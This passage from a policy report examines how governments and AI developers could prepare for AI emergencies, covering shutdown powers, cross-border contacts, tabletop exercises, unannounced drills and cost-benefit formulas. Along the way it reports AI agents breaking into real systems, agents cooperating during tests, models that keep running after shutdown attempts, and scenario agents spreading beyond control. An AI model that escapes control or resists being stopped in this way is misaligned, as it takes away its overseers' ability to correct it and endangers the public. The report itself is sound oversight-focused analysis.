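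The British policy institute Chatham House suggests limiting such powers by having governments define trigger conditions in advance. The powers would become available automatically when an event met those conditions. Officials could then demand data and impose temporary restrictions, subject to judicial limits and strict transparency rules. To cover failures that no test anticipated, the triggers would have to describe symptoms, such as a model still running an hour after its developer tried to stop it.

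Later review lets officials act quickly without making the decision permanent. Suppose switching off a widely used model costs its customers $10 million an hour, and the suspected failure would do $5 billion of damage if it were real. If the order expires after 48 hours unless a judge extends it, a false alarm costs $480 million. Officials who are confident that the shutdown would prevent the damage should then act if they think the failure is at least 10% likely to be real. If the model stays off for 19 days, as Fable 5 did, a false alarm costs about $4.6 billion, and officials would need to be more than 90% sure. An early expiry date therefore makes it reasonable to act on much weaker evidence, as long as judges don't routinely extend every order.

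### Amodei's proposals and the case against new powers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

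The plan is mostly preventive. It would not replace a power to order a shutdown, because blocking a training run does nothing about a model that is already serving customers. The resident evaluators could be the plan's most useful part in an emergency, because they would already understand the company's systems. An official with a new legal power but without that knowledge might not know which systems to shut down.

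Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control. The objection has some merit, since a large developer can afford outside testing and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. It is weaker against a narrow emergency power, which costs a small company little unless an official uses it.

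A better argument against shutdown powers is that they would not have shortened the main delay in the incidents of 2026, which was in noticing the break-ins. Another is that they might delay reports to the state. If reporting an odd result could lead to a shutdown order the same day, a company's lawyers may want to be quite sure that the result counts as an incident before anyone reports it.

Officials may also misjudge how much harm a shutdown would do. A state agency that sees a dangerous model may not know that 200 hospitals use it to check prescriptions. If several states could order shutdowns, a developer could receive conflicting orders about the same model. A government could also threaten to switch off a company's product to punish its executives for their politics or to win a contract dispute. Judicial review would discourage this, but a company might give in before a judge heard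 the case.

These objections are strong against an open-ended power, but weaker against a short-term order that only a few named officials can give, with published reasons and an exemption for essential services that have no backup. Such an order may be most useful for keeping a system off. Before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, an outside official could have asked for evidence that the company understood the cause. The official might also have missed that the agents were cooperating, but would not have had a model release deadline to meet.

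Companies would have less reason to stay silent if one office received reports in confidence and offered technical help, while a different official decided on shutdown orders under a higher standard of evidence. The first office would still have to pass on anything that threatened lives, so companies would still have some reason to hesitate to report.

### Acting across borders

Suppose a thief copies an American company's model and runs it on rented computers in Singapore, through an account registered to a Dutch firm. The developer needs to quickly reach someone in Singapore who can get the account suspended. That person has to confirm that the caller is genuine, receive enough evidence, and have the legal right to act on a foreign request. The hosting company may agree to suspend the account voluntarily. If it doesn't, formal requests for legal help between countries often take months.

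Parts of an emergency contact network already exist. New York will require each large developer to give the state a first, second and third contact for official enquiries, though the law does not require anyone to answer at night. The cybercrime treaty known as the Budapest Convention requires each member country to keep a contact point open at all hours. Governments could add AI emergencies to the duties of these contact points instead of building a new network, but China does not belong to the treaty.

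Confidentiality rules could delay a warning even when both sides want to cooperate. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may share incident reports with "other governmental entities", which is broader. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows European authorities to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Negotiating such an agreement during an emergency would take too long.

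Chatham House recommends drafting agreements in advance. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases that warm the climate. Countries had a full American-led draft years before they were ready to sign, so they could move fairly quickly once they were. An AI agreement would need settled core duties, parts that governments could adapt to the crisis, and existing bodies to carry it out.

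If countries agreed on red lines, each would know when to use these arrangements. For example, governments might have to warn one another if an AI helped someone design a biological weapon. They would also need a more general red line to cover unfamiliar failures. It might be crossed when a model keeps operating abroad after its developer has tried and failed to stop it. The first government to see this could then share what it knew without having to show that the event fitted a named category.

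Chatham House thinks joint response teams are most feasible among allies, whose AI safety institutes already test models together and whose governments already share intelligence. Such teams could help diagnose a failure in a country without its own experts. Teams limited to allies would leave out China, which makes many of the openly available models an attacker might use. Rivals could at least keep a direct line between senior officials, like the one Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. A government about to cut a shared network could use the line to explain that it was isolating an AI system, so that the other side did not mistake the outage for an attack.

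## How should AI emergency readiness be tested, shared and paid for?

AI developers publish plans for responding to emergencies, but none seems to have published the results of a drill. Policy institutes have run many discussion exercises, which are good at exposing missing plans but can't show whether anyone could stop a real model in time, as an unannounced, timed drill could. Readiness may cost little compared with the damage it could prevent, but companies have reason to spend too little on it because most of the benefit would go to other people.

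### What developers have promised

California's AI law requires large developers to publish how they would identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The incident section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detection and triage, investigation and response, and reporting to outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework* covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Regulators can check these documents, but they can't tell from a written process how quickly a company would carry it out.

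In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on whether they defined escalation procedures for incidents.

| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 75% | NVIDIA |
| 50% | Anthropic, G42, xAI |
| 25% | Amazon, Magic, OpenAI |
| 10% | Meta |
| 0% | Cohere, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Naver |

NVIDIA ranked first because it promised "regular safety drills" to test its emergency plans. Anthropic promised to develop procedures for pausing training, handling security incidents and restricting access to a model. xAI described its response in more detail but kept discretion over every step.

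NVIDIA is mainly a chip maker, so its lead may not mean much. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the leading group of developers may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. OpenAI's score predates its new framework.

Some companies do rehearse in private. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. They think it would most likely be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios, and Anthropic declined to comment. But the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, who might restrict AI after such an event. That could lead to better laws, but it wouldn't restore the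 services that an attack had cut off.

The best public evidence of how fast anyone can stop a model therefore comes from real events. Anthropic took at most seven hours to disable Fable 5 after the government's order, and the UK AI Security Institute ended its test runs within an hour of an alert. Neither case provides a measure of how well customers could work without the model.

### Exercises around a table

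RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations of crises caused by advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes exercises in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the officials who advise the US president on national security. Participants don't have to prepare.

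RAND ran an AI emergency scenario four times in 2025 with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials. In the first round, players learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, they learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

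The participants' preferred responses depended on the culprit and often conflicted. They wanted to mobilise against China if it had launched the attack, but wanted its help to lock down networks if an AI system was acting alone. They also looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of essential infrastructure. Nuclear planners reasoned similarly when they began planning for the loss of a pump regardless of the cause.

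In every run, participants questioned whether the United States could shut down robots and control systems widely, so they wanted ways to shut down only the riskiest ones. To do that, the government would need to know which systems were in use and be able to quickly reach the companies that made them, some of which were abroad. In one run, participants pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the communication networks needed to organise this. Participants also said that the country had not worked out a response plan or built the means to carry one out.

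Peter Huang, a participant in a simulation in Washington in April 2025, made a similar complaint. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants played American agencies and foreign governments that had received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The scenario later added signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. Huang said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered every threat.

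Participants' requests depend heavily on the scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 people, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus caused a pandemic. The participants' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Participants in the robot exercises instead asked for rapid analysis of AI systems, tougher infrastructure and a response plan. A government that bought whatever one group requested would be preparing mainly for that group's scenario. RAND plans to look for needs that recur across scenarios, which should be a better guide to failures nobody has imagined.

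### What a discussion cannot test

In a discussion exercise, the facilitator gives responders facts that they would have to discover for themselves in a real emergency. RAND's players, for example, learned in a briefing that AI agents were behind the attack. An exercise that begins this way doesn't test how long responders would take to notice the problem. Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into real systems.

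Talking through an emergency also makes difficult actions look easy. A player can say "isolate the data centre" in two seconds, but in a real emergency the engineer with the right password may be asleep, or the hosting company may refuse to act until it has confirmed who is calling. No customer loses anything when a player orders a shutdown in an exercise, so players' willingness to order one is weak evidence of what they would do in office.

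RAND's reports list the capabilities that participants wanted but don't show that those capabilities would work. Smith and colleagues plan to give future players some of them, such as a quick way to identify an attacker, and see whether they help. But the facilitator will still have to decide how well each capability works.

Discussion exercises are still worth running because they are cheap and busy senior officials can take part. They can reveal, for example, that two agencies each expect the other to call the developer, a problem the agencies can fix the next day, before paying for a full drill.

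### An unannounced drill

A better test would start without warning, perhaps at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. An outside examiner would choose a scenario the responders had never seen. One or two people at the company would know about the drill so that they could call it off if something went wrong.

The examiner might release a harmless test agent into the company's systems, where it requests tools it shouldn't have and ignores the first command to stop. The examiner could also make the duty engineer's usual chat system unavailable and declare one important password stolen. A few customers who had agreed to take part would lose access to the model and have to use their backup.

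| Stage | What the examiner times | Evidence that the stage is complete |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | From the agent's first bad action to the first person raising the alarm | The call or message |
| Decide | From the alarm to permission to stop the agent | A record of who gave permission and when |
| Stop | From permission to the last action by the last copy | Network traffic and power use, since a dashboard may be wrong |
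| Restore | From the stop to customers doing essential work again | Finished tasks that the examiner has checked |

Timing starts at the first bad action because a company that started timing at the alarm could pass even after overlooking the problem for a week. The last stage matters because a company could stop a model in five minutes but leave a hospital unable to check prescriptions for two days. The nuclear industry's 2014 delivery trials were easier than this test in several ways, since participants knew the date and simulated much of the physical work.

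The scenario only has to be new to the people responding. It can't be completely unforeseen, because somebody has to write it. The examiner could ask a hospital pharmacist or a power engineer to help, since they would worry about different things from AI researchers. The company should keep the scenario and the results out of its models' training data, or a later model might learn to recognise a drill.

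Passing one drill is weak evidence that a company is ready for an emergency. A company that could stop an AI agent within thirty minutes only 70% of the time would probably pass a single drill, but its chance of passing four independent drills in a row is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Several short drills a year would therefore be better evidence than one elaborate exercise.

A mistake during a drill could cause a real outage, so early drills should involve only a small part of the service. Staff might also dismiss a real emergency as another drill. They should treat every alarm as real until the examiner ends the exercise with a code word agreed in advance.

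The company should publish its drill times and failures, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The results would help lawmakers by showing which systems a developer can turn off. Curi reports that a proposal to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI has support from both parties and some of the industry, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems.

### When readiness pays for itself

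Let *C* be the yearly cost of readiness, *L* the loss an emergency would cause, and *r* the share of that loss that readiness would avoid. If the chance of such an emergency in any year is *p*, readiness saves *p* × *r* × *L* a year on average. It breaks even when

*p* = *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*).

Suppose readiness costs $30 million a year, roughly what an average American nuclear site paid upfront for its reforms. If it would prevent 20% of a $10 billion loss, it breaks even when *p* is 1.5% a year, or about one emergency every 67 years. These figures are illustrative, and the break-even point depends heavily on them. The table keeps the cost at $30 million.

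| Loss from one emergency | Break-even chance if readiness avoids 5% | If it avoids 20% | If it avoids 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 60% a year | 15% a year | 6% a year |
| $10 billion | 6% a year | 1.5% a year | 0.6% a year |
| $100 billion | 0.6% a year | 0.15% a year | 0.06% a year |

Doubling the cost doubles every percentage. Developers' thresholds for severe harm span nearly the whole range of losses. Stelling and colleagues quote an xAI threshold of $1 billion in damage, while OpenAI's begins at hundreds of billions. The formula also counts only money, so a decision-maker would have to consider deaths separately or put a price on them.

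The hardest number to estimate is *p*, especially for a failure that no evaluation covered. An engineer can count how often a pump fails to start, and a developer assessing a listed danger such as cyberattack can at least test the model's skill and count attempted attacks. But nobody knows what to count for a danger that nobody has thought of. Past incidents are a poor guide because models change every few months and the records include only the failures that someone noticed. The value of *r* is also uncertain because it depends on whether the plan suits an event that the planners never imagined.

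Many industry insiders told Curi they expect a major event within six to twelve months. If they are right, *p* is far above 1.5%. But the executives Curi describes mostly expect a cyberattack, which is already on developers' lists, so their forecasts are weak evidence about unlisted dangers.

A company's board could use the formula without estimating *p* exactly, by asking whether anyone is confident that it is below 1.5% a year. The break-ins that companies disclosed in 2026 make that confidence hard to justify, because each developer involved had believed that its tests were safe or that the risk was acceptable. They don't show that *p* is above 1.5%, though, because they did far less than $10 billion of damage.

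### Why companies may spend too little

The break-even point is higher for a company that would bear only part of the loss. Suppose the company would bear 10% of the $10 billion through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the rest. Readiness would then pay for itself for the company only if *p* was at least 15%. If *p* was 5%, readiness would cost $30 million a year and save society $100 million a year, but it would save the company only $10 million.

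Mengesha argues that this mismatch leads to systematic underinvestment. Each company would also prefer its rivals to pay, and fixed commitments are unattractive because they limit managers' freedom and weaken the company's position in negotiations with regulators.

Uncertainty can make cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute jointly to prevent a climate disaster. Contributions collapsed when players didn't know how much was needed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. AI developers face similar uncertainty, since they disagree about where the dangerous threshold lies.

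Companies may have a stronger interest in readiness than the argument implies. A catastrophe could lead to laws that threaten the whole business, and the executives in Curi's report are preparing for that. But those laws would probably apply to careful companies as well as the one that caused the accident, so a company still gets only part of the benefit of its caution.

Mengesha would attach rewards and penalties to the proposed registry of emergency plans. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing, government contracts or lighter regulation. They could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when one of their declared triggers occurred. But a company could protect its bond by declaring very few triggers, and the bond would give it no reason to act on a danger its triggers didn't cover. Linking the bond to drill results would work better. A company that promised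 to stop a model in thirty minutes would lose part of its bond if the examiner measured two hours. Insurers could also charge less for good drill results, though they would have to estimate *p* to set any price.

Government could also pay directly. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from government, industry and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. Incident response playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Public-private partnerships, which could fund security measures that no company can justify commercially, came sixth for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, the testing company involved in Anthropic's incidents, and the paper discloses that Irregular could gain business from such partnerships. The playbooks are not among its examples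 of recommendations that might benefit Irregular, so their ranking is somewhat less open to suspicion.

### A shared reserve

AI companies could share some of the cost, as American nuclear plants do with their two depots. An AI depot would be mostly people, contracts and computers that companies could borrow. The budget below shows one way to spend the $30 million, and its figures are also illustrative.

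| Part of the reserve | Yearly cost | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve computing | $12 million | Running a trusted model for essential customers |
| Vetted specialists | $10 million | Helping to investigate, stop and repair |
| Common interfaces | $3 million | Letting customers and hosts switch without rewriting software |
| Contracts, drills and management | $5 million | Settling the terms in advance and testing everything |

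Keeping 2,000 AI chips idle would be wasteful, costing about $35 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. If other customers could use the chips but had to return them within an hour when asked, the reserve might pay only a third of that. Developers could also agree to pause training runs in an emergency and lend the chips they were using, which would cost little until an emergency occurred.

The reserve would need models from at least two developers, because a backup with the same fault as the original would be useless. It couldn't replace a popular model for every customer at once if a bad update affected them all, so the contracts would have to put hospitals and power companies ahead of customers such as advertising agencies, and limit them to essential work.

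The specialists' budget could pay for 20 people at $500,000 each, including the cost of keeping them on call. Participants in RAND's exercises noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, so many of the specialists would probably come from developers. Gekker and colleagues recommend a form of personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. The vetting has to happen before an emergency, since no company will want to give a rival's unvetted employee access to its systems during one. Joining one another's drills would let the specialists learn unfamiliar systems before they had to repair them.

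AI services should share common interfaces, so that a hospital's software can send the same request to its usual model or the backup and read the answer from either. Hosting companies also need a standard way to receive a stop request and confirm who sent it. Each developer should keep its own credentials for sending these requests, because a central store of everyone's credentials would be a tempting target.

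Contracts signed in advance would specify who pays, how soon help must arrive and who is liable if the backup model makes a mistake. They would also cover confidentiality and competition law, so that rivals could share technical details during an emergency without consulting lawyers first. If six developers split the $30 million equally, each would pay $5 million a year. Smaller developers could pay according to their revenue. A company that refused to join would still benefit if members contained an emergency that might have reached its customers. Governments could prevent this by requiring companies to join before they can sell to public agencies.

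### Could readiness excuse risky releases?

A company with a good emergency plan might release a model that it would otherwise have held back. A modest increase in risk would be enough to cancel the plan's benefit. If readiness avoids 20% of the loss from each emergency but encourages decisions that make emergencies 25% more likely, the expected loss is unchanged, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

People relax one safeguard when they trust another. Anthropic switched off its models' cyber filters during tests partly because it believed the network was sealed. An emergency plan, especially an untested one, could create the same false comfort.

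A one-way rule would reduce this danger by allowing a failed drill to delay a release, but never allowing a successful one to justify releasing a model that had failed its safety tests. Under this rule, lighter regulation is the wrong reward for a good emergency plan, because it weakens prevention in exchange for better response. Access to public computing or government contracts would give companies a reason to prepare without weakening the tests.

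### Would prevention be a better use of the money?

For a known fault, prevention is often cheaper than emergency response. Closing an open internet connection costs almost nothing compared with investigating a break-in. Prevention also has to come first for harms that are over before anyone can respond, since *r* is close to zero for these.

The formula can be used to compare spending on readiness with spending on prevention. If *p*, the yearly chance of the emergency, is 2% and readiness avoids 20% of a $10 billion loss, readiness saves $40 million a year on average. Spending the same amount on prevention would do better only if it cut *p* to below 1.6%. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, so Mengesha's view that additional effort should go to response remains a judgement.

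Some preventive measures, such as limiting what an agent can access, may stop failures that nobody predicted. But a developer can't write a test or filter for a danger it hasn't thought of, though it can still practise stopping a model for any reason.

Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. The engineers who would build a better stop system may also be the ones who secure the test networks, and taking them off that work could cause the kind of emergency the stop system is meant to handle. A company could begin with one small drill and a written list of who is authorized to order a stop. The drill would show whether the company loses the most time noticing the problem, deciding what to do, stopping the system or restoring service, and so where its engineers' time would help most.
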